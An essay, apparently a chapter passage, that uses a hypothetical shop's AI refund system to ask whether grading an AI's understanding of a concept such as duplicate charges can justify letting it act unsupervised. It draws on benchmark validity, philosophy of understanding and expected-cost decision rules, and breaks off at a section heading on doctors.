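# Can an AI system's understanding of a concept be graded well enough to license action?

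## What it would mean to license action on understanding

Institutions often require people to show understanding before allowing them to act. Law graduates sit a bar exam before they may represent clients. A doctor checks that a patient understands what refusing a treatment would mean before honouring the refusal. A surgical trainee operates alone only after satisfying a supervisor. In each case, someone examines a small sample of what the person can say or do, concludes that the person understands, and then stops checking every step.

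Companies now give AI systems work that people used to do, and it looks attractive to license these systems as we license people, by testing whether a system understands a concept and, if it does, letting it act on that concept without asking first. This works only if the test measures understanding and that understanding affects what the system does once nobody is checking.

### A refund desk

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI system to answer customers' messages about their bills. The system can read a customer's payment record and issue refunds, but an employee approves every refund. The shop would like to drop that approval for complaints about duplicate charges, provided the system understands what a duplicate charge is.

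A duplicate charge means the shop has taken payment more than once for a single purchase. Some cases make this *concept* harder to apply than it sounds. A customer who buys two identical lamps in one afternoon sees two equal charges, and neither is a duplicate. A bank may list a temporary hold beside the final payment for a day or two until the hold lapses. A subscription renews at the same price every month. A real duplicate can show up as two unequal amounts if the bank converted the second payment at a different exchange rate.

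The *scope* is the set of questions or situations, with their frequencies, over which the shop claims the system understands the concept. The frequencies matter because the same system's overall accuracy depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose the system judges 99 per cent of ordinary complaints correctly but only 60 per cent of those that involve a temporary hold. If holds make up 2 per cent of complaints, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they make up 30 per cent, it is right about 87 per cent of the time.

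A *grade* measures how well a system understands one concept. It can be a score, a level on a scale, or a probability that the system has mastered the concept. The shop also needs a *standard*, which is the grade it requires before giving permission.

A *licence* is permission to carry out a defined class of actions without a human approving each one first. Here that might be refunds of up to £50, to the original card, once per order. A high grade does not confer a licence. As *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out, a system that does well on every test still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The reverse is more worrying. An operator can give a weak model broad credentials, as Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

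### Models, benchmarks, activations, agents

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text, rather than write rule by rule, so that it can produce, translate or summarise text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction as layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes.

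Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations, the numbers the units compute while processing an input, change from one question to the next. If the network contains anything like a concept of a duplicate charge, that concept should leave some trace in the activations while the model processes a complaint, so some researchers look for concepts there.

A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Most claims about what AI systems understand rest on benchmark scores.

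A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model inside software that feeds it outside information and turns its output into actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Zhu and Cai write the whole system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$. At the refund desk, $M$ is the language model, $H$ is the software that fetches payment records and caps the size of a refund, $E$ is the payment system and the incoming complaints, and $U$ is the shop, which delegates the authority. A quiz given to the model alone tests only $M$.

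### From a test score to permission

The shop's reasoning, written out, goes like this:

1. The system passed these tests.
2. So it understands the concept.
3. So it will apply the concept correctly in new cases.
4. So it may act.

People who design exams have worried about arguments like this for decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test. Broader conclusions need more evidence. The shop's conclusion is broad, and any step in its argument could fail.

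The pass may be weaker evidence than it looks. If the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as data contamination, the score is inflated. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from benchmark results, audited its own scores using Kane's approach. Six of the nine anchors it could test (the reference points that keep the scale fixed) functioned differently for models released in different years. That pattern is consistent with contamination, though models from different years differ in other ways too. The audit also found that agreement on how models rank does not establish any model's absolute level. The shop's standard requires a particular level, so agreement on rankings is not enough to show that a model meets it.

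A failed test can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. A model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still show the capacity in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Even a genuine pass may not show that the system understands. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of recorded observations, and EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. A pass mark of 80 per cent would therefore admit LOOK-UP and reject EQUATION, even though only EQUATION can answer correctly when given a time that is not in the table.

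In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa describes a similar case, a model trained on street directions around Manhattan. Its directions were accurate 99 per cent of the time, but when Vafa's team tried to reconstruct the map behind them, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through a right-angled grid.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit more than one rule. Suppose every duplicate in the shop's test is two equal amounts on one day, and no other question in the test has that pattern. Then "understands duplicate charges" and "flags equal amounts on one day" predict the same score, although they predict different answers for the customer with the two lamps. Adding any number of questions of the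 same kind will not help the shop tell which description is correct.

Chen and colleagues observe that people could agree on every fact about an AI psychiatrist and still disagree about letting it prescribe, because they mean different things by "understanding". One might take good performance to *be* understanding, while another takes it as evidence of something inside the system. Theories of understanding differ on this point.

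Even a system that has the concept may misapply it outside the conditions of the test. A test question about a duplicate charge is a short paragraph containing little beyond the relevant facts, while the agent has a refund tool and must find those facts in a rambling email and sixty lines of payment history. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, list four ways a model answering questions differs from an agent built on the same model: inputs, possible outputs, interactions with an environment and internal processing. They also separate capability, what a system would usually manage if it tried, from propensity, what it tends to do. They call their case preliminary and the question empirical, but some evidence exists. Zhu and Cai cite a study of AI systems running an atomic-force microscope, in which systems that answered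 questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

The last step is from correct judgement to permission. The system may be right that a charge is a duplicate and still be wrong to refund it, because the customer's bank has already reversed the payment or because the person writing does not own the account. No test of the concept covers either problem. The concept also doesn't settle how many mistakes are tolerable. At 98 per cent accuracy, the system gets 20 decisions wrong in every thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong refund costs the shop and whether the shop can get the money back. Zhu and Cai propose widening what a system may do only where there is evidence of competence, bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery. On that view, a grade of understanding could be at most part of the case for a licence.

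### When every step is sound and the argument still fails

It would be natural to check the steps one at a time and, if each holds, to accept the conclusion. Reynolds argues that this is not enough. In symbols, with $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two inferences and $\mathrm{Warr}$ for "has enough support for its declared use":

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

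Good support for each inference does not add up to good support for running one after the other, because the first may not end where the second begins. Reynolds asks evaluators to compare five things at every join. For the refund desk the comparison might come out like this:

| | The test | The job |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The language model alone | The model with payment records, a refund tool and the shop's instructions |
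| Cases | 200 questions that staff wrote | Whatever customers send in |
| Conditions | One question at a time, all facts given | Long threads, missing facts, some dishonest senders |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Correct refund |
| Period | One week in March | The next six months |

Both columns are about "duplicate charges", but they differ in all five rows, and each difference needs its own evidence. Reynolds gives an example from legal research. A model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly when given the legal texts, and lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from an application that has to find its own sources. Even if both findings are true, the application could still miss a controlling precedent in a fifth of its memos, because neither study measured missing precedents.

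Matching all five rows still does not guarantee the result. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of its draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo after a lawyer's review. To predict the final memo from the score, one needs

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B).$$

The probability of a final result given the score is a sum over the possible states of the draft, where each term is the probability of that state given the score times the probability of the result given both. A study of reviewers normally supplies only $P(Z \mid D)$, which leaves out the score. The substitution is safe if, once the draft's state is known, the score gives no further information about how review will go. It fails if high-scoring systems make subtler mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, because the average catch rate then overstates how often reviewers will catch the mistakes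 of the systems that did best on the benchmark.

### Why grade understanding at all

With so many places to go wrong, the shop might ask what it gains by bringing understanding in. It could simply count correct refunds.

A count of past successes covers the cases in the sample and others like them, while a grade of understanding is meant to cover cases that nobody tested. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with too many possible situations for developers to try in advance, and a customer inbox is one. If the shop starts selling on instalments next spring, equal charges a month apart will be legitimate. A person who understands what a duplicate charge is would recognise this without being taught, but a list of the system's past successes doesn't show whether the system would.

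There is some evidence that grades can predict performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated tasks by the demands they make, drew up ability profiles of 15 language models across 63 tasks, and used both to predict success on individual new questions. These predictions were better than those of methods that didn't use such ratings, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. But the abilities were broad ones, such as reasoning and knowledge, so the results don't show whether a grade for one narrow concept would predict as well.

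The rival view is that only measured performance on the task counts. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend a close relative of it, aimed at intelligence and not at understanding. Write $f_M(t)$ for how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ for the distribution from which the tasks come. What evaluators should estimate, they argue, is expected performance,

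$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

together with how success falls off as tasks get harder, since two models with the same average may fail in quite different places. A hidden trait behind the scores, in their view, adds nothing to what the performance curve already shows. Part of their complaint is that nobody can define intelligence, and this has less force against a concept like "duplicate charge", which the shop can define rather well. The complaint about hidden traits applies to both.

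Others reach a similar position from practice. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos told the Harvard Gazette that specialised models are useful whether or not what they do counts as understanding. Chen and colleagues allow that performance may matter most for AI systems that serve as tools. Reynolds describes the procedure that would follow, called replacement, which is to sample real requests, run the complete workflow and count the defects in the output, without assessing general ability. The shop would let the system decide a few thousand real complaints while employees checked every decision, and would grant the licence if wrong refunds were rare enough.

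A defender of grading will say that the count no longer applies once the shop introduces instalments. The rival can answer that the shop should then suspend the licence and count again, and that a grade nobody has checked against instalments is only a forecast. Both sides need to know the scope, because nobody can interpret an average over complaints without knowing which complaints it covers and how often each kind occurs. They disagree about whether a grade for a concept predicts untested cases better than the record of tested cases does.

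## What understanding a concept consists of, and how it comes in degrees

A grade of understanding can improve on a count of past successes only if it measures something besides those successes. Philosophers have proposed several things it could measure. Most were writing about people, often scientists, but each proposal also suggests a way to examine a machine.

### Connections, abilities, representations

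One widely shared idea is that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) finds this idea in the work of Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm. Kvanvig writes of grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between items of information. Grimm writes of seeing how parts fit together, and he emphasizes dependence, meaning what makes the difference between one outcome and another.

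A refund system might have memorised that a temporary hold is not a duplicate charge. If it also understands why, it knows that the bank has set the money aside but the shop hasn't taken it. If the hold later goes through as a second payment, that reason no longer applies and the system's answer should change. An examiner testing for this understanding would change one fact at a time and check that the answer changes when, and only when, it should.

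Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2015), describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an entry is not a duplicate can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and do the same for similar cases. An examiner could test each ability separately, and a system might well have some and lack others.

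Accounts of understanding may place too much weight on explanation. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, borrows a counterexample from Peter Lipton. Galileo asked what would happen if heavier objects fell faster and someone tied a light weight to a heavy one. The light weight should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair weighs more than either and should fall faster than both. So acceleration can't depend on mass. Lipton thinks that a person who follows this argument comes to understand something about falling, although it doesn't explain what acceleration does depend on. Similarly, a refund system could conclude that the second line on a customer's statement isn't a duplicate charge because the shop's accounts show only one payment received, without knowing what the second line is. An examiner who required an explanation of that line would fail the system even though it had reached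 the right answer for a good reason.

Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) that to understand a thing is to have a mental representation of it that one could modify in small ways, where the modified version would support useful inferences about the thing or useful interactions with it. Understanding, on this account, doesn't require an explanation. Context determines which modifications matter and what counts as useful. Kelp takes this to require at least an ability to correct small errors or to use the representation in new cases. To test the refund system this way, one could tell it that the shop now sells on instalments and check whether its verdicts on equal monthly charges change while its other verdicts stay the same.

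Kelp has two objections. The first is that someone could invent a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants on the floor of the Indian Ocean, and could revise it fluently, without understanding elephants any better. Kelp also thinks that a being that knew everything would understand everything, even if it could not draw an inference or manipulate its representations. This second objection matters little to the shop, since such a being would never issue a refund. But the first is relevant, because a system can adapt a false picture of how banks work as smoothly as a true one. A test of adaptability therefore also needs a check on accuracy.

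### Knowing enough for the task

Kelp's own account starts with maximal understanding, which someone has of a phenomenon if they know everything there is to know about it and their knowledge is as well connected as it could be. To show why connection matters, Kelp describes a person who knows four things about a strip of litmus paper: that a sample turned it red, that only acids do this and all acids do, that the sample was an acid, and that this is why the paper turned red. This person seems to have a decent understanding. But if they heard each fact from a different source, in a different language, and have not yet put the facts together, they understand very little, even though they know just as much. Knowledge is well connected when a person's beliefs are based on one another in the way the facts support and explain one another.

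How well someone understands then depends on how close they come to this ideal. Saying outright that someone "understands" means that they come close enough for a task set by the context. In Kelp's definition, "S understands P" is true in a context if and only if S is close enough to complete, well-connected knowledge of P to be sufficiently likely to succeed at any task about P that the context determines, supposing that S also had the necessary skills and used them in favourable conditions.

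The supposition about skills covers cases like the dyslexic student, who may know enough to answer every question on a written exam but still be unable to complete it. The task can also be very easy in some contexts. When adults discuss what small children understand, a few simple multiple-choice questions may be enough. Wilkenfeld had similarly pointed out that a pupil may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of a primary school but not by those of a committee appointing a professor. The shop therefore couldn't learn anything from a certificate saying that an AI system "understands duplicate charges" unless the certificate named the tasks.

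This comes closer than any of the other accounts to "understands well enough to act", though it doesn't quite equate understanding with competence. Success has to come from what the system knows, so a run of lucky guesses would not count. A system can also understand without being competent, because the definition assumes it has the necessary skills. It could know all it needs to about duplicate charges but be hopeless at finding the relevant line in a payment history. It would then understand by Kelp's definition, but the shop still shouldn't let it issue refunds.

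The suspicion is more justified when someone uses the definition to argue for a licence. Suppose the task is to handle next year's complaints. "The system understands duplicate charges" then means, roughly, that the system knows enough to handle those complaints correctly. The shop can't use that claim as evidence of how the system will do next year, because it would need such evidence before it could make the claim.

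Kelp's account of degrees is more promising. If an examiner could measure how much a system knows about duplicate charges, and how well connected that knowledge is, without counting refunds, the result might predict refunds. But Kelp doesn't provide such a measure. In a footnote, he says it is tempting to treat completeness as breadth and connectedness as depth, but he declines to work out the details and adds that nobody else had come close to a detailed account of degrees either.

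The account also may not fit machines, since philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief and disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. This problem seems fixable. Kelp says the argument would still work with justified belief in place of knowledge, and Chen and colleagues suggest replacing beliefs with internal representations that carry the same causal or explanatory content.

### When people say that someone understands

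People use the word "understand" to decide whom to trust. In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) ran four online experiments on when people use it, comparing "understands why" with "knows why".

In one experiment, people read about Richard, who has heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but can't answer any follow-up questions. They rated, on a seven-point scale, either whether Richard knows why the oddities occur or whether he understands why. Ratings for "knows" were higher. When Richard had never learned of the connection, both ratings were low and didn't differ reliably. Another experiment followed a student, Edward, as he learned in four stages how an asteroid impact led to the extinction of the dinosaurs. Both ratings rose at every stage, and once Edward was no longer totally ignorant, ratings for "understands" were always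 lower than ratings for "knows".

The remaining two experiments asked what people do with the word. Participants read about eight characters who accidentally make an "X" appear on a computer screen. At the shallow end, a character knows only which keys did it; at the deep end, one has learned more than anyone else about the software and hardware, down to the physics. Participants rated each character's knowledge and understanding, and also said how good a person the character would be to consult. For each participant, the researchers calculated how closely the ratings moved together across the eight characters, then averaged these correlations:

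| Question about the character (65 participants) | Correlation with "knows why" | Correlation with "understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Could they help someone answer a quiz question about making an "X" appear? | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Could they help solve a technical problem with a computer? | 0.678 | 0.735 |

The choice of word made no difference for the fact itself, but "understands" was the better guide for a related problem. In the last experiment, 47 people also judged whether the character could fix a faulty computer unaided. Across both kinds of help, the correlation was 0.72 for understanding and 0.62 for knowledge.

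So people seem to treat understanding as a reason to hand someone a problem that nobody has seen them solve, which is what the shop hopes to do. But the differences the studies found are modest, and, as Wilkenfeld and colleagues say, a correlation doesn't show that the purpose of the word "understanding" is to pick out experts. The researchers also excluded many participants, mostly for not finishing or for misreading the stories. In the first experiment they excluded 188 people and kept 142. Every story also told the reader how deep the character's knowledge went, whereas the shop has to work that out from answers, and the experiments don't show that people can do this.

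### Half a concept each

Suppose the shop is choosing between two systems. ORDERS has learned everything about purchases, including that two lamps mean two payments and that a subscription renews every month, but it has learned nothing about banks. BANKS has learned how statements work, including temporary holds and converted currencies, but can't tell one purchase from two. Each system is always right on complaints that depend on its half of the concept, and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right.

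| Complaints that turn on purchases | ORDERS, overall accuracy | BANKS, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |

One system outperforms another on every mix of complaints only if it is at least as accurate on both kinds and more accurate on one. Neither system meets that condition here, so their ranking on duplicate charges depends entirely on the mix. The scope specifies the mix, which gives a usable number. That number forecasts how each system will perform on one shop's inbox, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept each system has.

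The shop with mostly bank-related complaints should prefer BANKS, even if one could break the tie in favor of ORDERS by arguing that its half of the concept is more central. Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, separate relations inside a phenomenon from its relations to other things. They say that an agent that has only the internal relations right understands the phenomenon but not its relation to others. The link between a purchase and the payments for it is internal to the idea of a duplicate charge, while banks' habits are external. By that reasoning, ORDERS understands duplicate charges and BANKS barely does.

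The problem gets worse if an engineer copies both bodies of knowledge into a third system, POOLED, which consults one or the other for each complaint but never both. It answers every question in the table correctly. Then a customer who bought two identical lamps writes in about three equal charges, one of them a temporary hold. If POOLED uses only its knowledge of purchases, it counts three charges for two lamps and refunds one. If it uses only its knowledge of banks, it sets the hold aside, finds two equal payments and again refunds one. No refund is due, because the two payments were for two lamps. POOLED has Kelp's litmus problem, because its knowledge is broad and accurate but not connected.

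Depth can also vary separately. Chen and colleagues cite a view, going back to Philip Kitcher, that one model is deeper than another if its principles are more basic. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than Kepler's because Kepler's follow from them. A system might know the deep principle about duplicates, which is to match completed payments against purchases, but not know how a particular bank marks a hold.

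Philosophers also disagree about how accuracy bears on understanding. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, argues that a representation needn't be accurate to provide understanding, so long as someone can manipulate it to serve the interests at hand. A rule such as "one order, one payment" is false for a shop that lets customers pay in instalments, but could still be a useful approximation. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy as a separate merit from intelligibility, which brings abilities with it. *Explicating objectual understanding* distinguishes three dimensions: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory answers to the facts, and how well justified they are in holding it. None of these proposals includes a way to weigh its dimensions against each other, so an examiner who reports a single grade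 has chosen a weighting, even if only implicitly.

### Do right answers settle the matter?

When the subject is a machine, there is a further dispute about whether anything besides its answers counts. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, give a pragmatist account, in which understanding shows in what a subject does with what it receives. They introduce a verifier $V$, the person or system doing the judging, who decides which inputs bear on an object. A subject's understanding of the object, in the view of that verifier, is fully characterised by the set

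$$S = \{(\vec{I}, I_{\text{out}}) : \vec{I} \in S_V^{*}\},$$

where $S_V^{*}$ contains every list of inputs that the verifier considers relevant and $I_{\text{out}}$ is what the subject produces from each. For the refund desk, this would be every complaint the shop thinks relevant, paired with the system's response.

The definition sets no pass mark, though others have built a formal exam on this kind of pragmatism. It also makes the verdict depend on what the verifier knows. Someone who can't tell English from French might see a model respond in French and conclude that it understands English. The staff who write the shop's questions will make the same sort of mistake if they have never heard of temporary holds.

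The standard objection is the philosopher Ned Block's conversational version of LOOK-UP, a machine with every reply stored in an enormous table. Its answers are fine, but most people feel it understands nothing. A pragmatist can accept that the machine understands because its answers are good, or can point out that real systems meet inputs for which nobody stored a reply. But the shop sees only a finite part of $S$, so even a convinced pragmatist has to guess at the rest.

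People who think internal structure matters should base that guess partly on how the system produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. In the first, the network has a single internal representation that unites many descriptions of one thing, such as "charged twice", "double billed" and a statement with two identical lines. In the second, it connects such representations into facts about the world. In the third, it has a compact mechanism that captures the principle behind many facts. They argue from studies of models' internals that language models can develop all three. Models also have cruder mechanisms, including memorised fragments of text, so a single model might apply a principle to one complaint but use a shortcut for the next.

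Structure alone isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

Others deny that systems trained on text understand anything. Some argue that a model trained to predict the next word has learned only which words tend to follow which. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that a simple training objective doesn't imply a simple result. The evidence favours their reply, since language models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be hard to do with only that knowledge of word patterns.

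Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue instead that training on text cannot ground understanding, however sophisticated the machine, because it provides no contact with what the words are about. Defenders reply that people who had such contact wrote the text. An AI refund agent also reads live payment records, which give it about as much contact with a charge as anyone at the shop has.

Stuart gives a third reason in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*. He ties practical understanding to skills that one has learned and is responsible for having, as a radiologist is responsible for having learned to see tumours in an X-ray. He thinks no current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding.

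### Disputes the shop can set aside

These disagreements matter for a licence only if the two sides expect different refunds, and in Stuart's case they mostly don't. Whether a system deserves credit for its skill doesn't affect how often it will use the skill correctly, and the shop has to answer for wrong refunds either way. It also doesn't matter for the licence whether understanding must be knowledge or could be justified belief, or whether it requires conscious experience. Unlike customers seeking a refund, people who use an AI therapist or companion partly want to be understood, and Chen and colleagues note that experience and personal history may matter more there.

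Bender and Koller's worry is harder to dismiss, because a lack of experience can cause specific mistakes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Asked what the person believes is inside, the early model GPT-3.5 could correctly answer "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still answered "chocolate", even though the person could now see the popcorn. A later study found that many such errors disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. The shop should look for facts about payments so obvious to people that nobody writes them down, but it needn't decide whether text can ground meaning.

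Anyone grading an AI system's understanding has to decide which system they are grading. Zhang and colleagues describe Bob, who can't explain or identify safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him. Bob with the prompts is a different candidate for a licence from Bob without them. Likewise, if a refund agent relies on software to flag temporary holds, a grade it earned with the software doesn't apply once someone switches the software off.

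Pragmatists and their opponents disagree about two questions. The first is whether good answers are what understanding consists of or only a sign of it, and this makes no difference to any refund. The second is whether examining the network's internals improves predictions of the system's answers, which could make a large difference to refunds. If the internals showed that a system matches completed payments against purchases, a pragmatist would have a reason to expect correct answers about instalments before any customer had asked, and could still refuse to call the mechanism "understanding".

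## How the cost of error sets the standard

A shop's AI system that judges 96 per cent of duplicate-charge complaints correctly may be good enough to issue £50 refunds but far from good enough to issue £5,000 ones. Its grade is the same, but each mistaken refund costs the shop more. The shop therefore can't set a standard for "understands duplicate charges" until it has decided what it will let the system do.

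### When to act and when to refer

Suppose the system has read a complaint and must either issue the refund or refer the case to an employee. Take as zero the outcome in which an employee settles the complaint correctly at no cost. Let $B$ be what the shop gains, compared with that, if the system acts and is right. Let $C$ be what the shop loses if the system acts and is wrong, and $R$ the cost of a referral. If $p$ is the probability that the refund is right, acting is worth $pB - (1-p)C$ on average and referring is worth $-R$. Acting is better when

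$$pB - (1-p)C > -R.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(B + C) > C - R$, so the system should act if

$$p > \frac{C - R}{B + C}.$$

At the refund desk, a right refund might earn £5 of goodwill because the customer gets an answer at once. A wrong one might cost £95, including the £50 refund and £45 of staff time to sort out the accounts. A referral costs £1. The standard is therefore 94/100, or 0.94. If the shop uses the same system for trade customers, whose orders run to thousands of pounds, a wrong refund might cost £4,995. With the other figures unchanged, the standard rises to 4,994/5,000, or about 0.999. The shop could tolerate six wrong refunds in a hundred at the refund desk, but only six in five thousand for trade customers. Larger sums don't make it harder to tell one payment from two, but showing that a system meets the stricter standard takes many more test questions.

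The standard also depends on the cost of a referral. If nobody is on duty at night and customers have to wait until morning, $R$ might be £20, and the standard falls to 0.75. If a referral costs more than a mistake, the formula gives a number below zero, and the system should act however unsure it is. A shop that cuts its support staff therefore has a reason to accept a worse system, which is uncomfortable but correct. The formula also assumes that employees get referred cases right. If they don't, the average cost of their mistakes should be added to $R$.

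The probability $p$ applies to each individual complaint, and an average over all complaints can mislead. The earlier system was right about 99 per cent of ordinary complaints but only 60 per cent of temporary holds. If holds make up 2 per cent of complaints, its overall accuracy is well above 0.94. But it loses the shop an average of £35 each time it acts on a hold, whereas a referral costs £1. Over a thousand complaints, the shop gains £3,220 if the system decides them all and £3,900 if it refers the twenty holds, provided there is a way to identify them.

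### Disasters, irreversible actions and copies

The formula treats $C$ as a single figure, but real mistakes vary in cost. Suppose that 999 of every thousand wrong refunds cost £95 each, and the other one helps a fraudster get into the payment system and costs £1 million. The average cost of a mistake is then about £1,095, and the standard rises from 0.94 to about 0.995. The shop can calculate this only if it knows about the rare case, and a trial that turned up sixty wrong refunds would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including one. If the loss would close the shop, the average understates the problem, because there would be no later gains to offset the loss.

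The system can sometimes wait instead of acting or referring the case immediately. With a temporary hold, it may be better to wait two days and see whether the hold lapses. Waiting is especially valuable when nobody can undo the action. The shop can cancel a credit to a customer's account, but it may never recover money sent to a bank card. Even if both mistakes cost £95 on the day, the shop can reliably correct only the credit when better information arrives.

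Averages also don't show whether mistakes are scattered or happen together. Suppose a team of clerks handles 1,000 complaints, and each decision has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The clerks make about fifty mistakes, and the £4,750 they lose on those cancels the £4,750 they gain on the rest. Suppose instead that a bank changes the layout of its statements, and the shop is 95 per cent sure that its AI system reads the new layout correctly. Every copy of the system reads it the same way, so the 1,000 decisions are either all right or all wrong. The shop has a 95 per cent chance of gaining £5,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing £95,000. The average is still zero, and 0.95 still meets the standard of 0.94, but a small shop should treat the two situations very differently. A thousand wrong refunds in a morning could also cost more than a thousand times as much as one if word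 spreads that the shop is paying out.

### Whether stakes affect what you know

Philosophers have debated a similar question, whether knowing something is enough to entitle a person to act on it. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) propose that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it, and that knowing it is also enough when the claim affects which option is best.

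Hawthorne and Stanley give the example of a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket. You reason that you will lose, so the ticket is worth nothing and you should take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, and they think the best explanation is that you don't know you will lose. Selling is also a mistake according to the formula for acting. You would gain a cent if the ticket loses and give up $4,999.99 if it wins, and keeping it costs nothing, so you should sell only if you are at least 99.9998 per cent sure that the ticket will lose. You are only 99.99 per cent sure.

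If someone offers you $5 for a lottery ticket with an expected return of $2, you should sell, but "I will lose" is a bad reason to do so, because you don't know that you will. Hawthorne and Stanley say that you can act instead on something you do know, such as how likely the ticket is to lose. Whether someone knows an outcome or only its likelihood can affect what they do. Someone who knows that rain is likely might take an umbrella on a walk, while someone who knows that it will rain might cancel the walk.

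A refund system that is 96 per cent sure should likewise base the refund on the charge very probably being a duplicate. If it records "duplicate" as a fact, a later step that needs more certainty, such as reporting a fault to the payment company, may rely on that record. Doubts can also add up. If the system is 95 per cent sure that both payments went through and, independently, 95 per cent sure that the customer made only one purchase, it is only about 90 per cent sure that both beliefs are true. A conclusion that depends on both therefore falls short of the 0.94 standard, even though each belief meets it.

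Fantl and McGrath (2002) argue in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* that two people can have the same evidence for a claim, yet only one of them be justified in believing it, because the other has more at stake. They hold that you are justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true. Their view is a form of pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical stakes affect what a person knows or may justifiably believe.

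The usual illustration is a trip to the bank. It is Friday, the queue is long, and you remember that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Suppose this makes it 95 per cent likely to be open tomorrow, and avoiding the queue is worth £5 to you. If finding the bank closed would only waste a journey, costing you £20, you should come back tomorrow, because you need to be only 80 per cent sure that it will be open. If it would also make you miss a mortgage payment, bringing the total cost to £995, you would need to be 99.5 per cent sure, so you should join the queue.

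Everyone in the debate can accept those two decisions. They disagree about whether you *know*, in the mortgage case, that the bank will be open. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of their later book, *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, Fantl and McGrath reason that if you know something, it is proper to act on it. In the mortgage case it isn't proper to act as if the bank will be open, so you don't know that it will be. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that you don't know, but they think Fantl and McGrath have the explanation backwards. In their view, coming back on Saturday is irrational *because* you don't know the bank will be open.

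The natural reply is that stakes change only how much evidence you need before you act. You know that the bank will be open in both cases, but in the mortgage case knowing isn't enough to act on. *Pragmatics without Pragmatism*, a reply to Fantl and McGrath, reports that many philosophers find stakes-dependent knowledge extremely implausible. If knowledge depended on stakes, you could stop knowing the bank's opening hours because you opened a letter from your mortgage lender. But the natural reply also has a problem, since it is odd to say "I know the bank will be open, but I can't count on it".

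McGrath (2018), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, considers two ways to defend the reply. On the first, your knowledge gives you a reason to wait, but the stakes defeat that reason. On the second, the reason survives, but acting on it would show a vice, such as recklessness. McGrath argues that neither defense avoids the conclusion that stakes affect knowledge.

Whoever is right about the word "know", an examiner should not let the cost of errors affect the grade. Otherwise, a system graded as understanding duplicate charges on Monday could lose that grade on Tuesday just because the shop raised its refund limit from £50 to £5,000. If the grade records only how well the system performs, the shop can work out the standard for the new limit and compare the existing grade with it.

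### How doctors assess a patient's understanding

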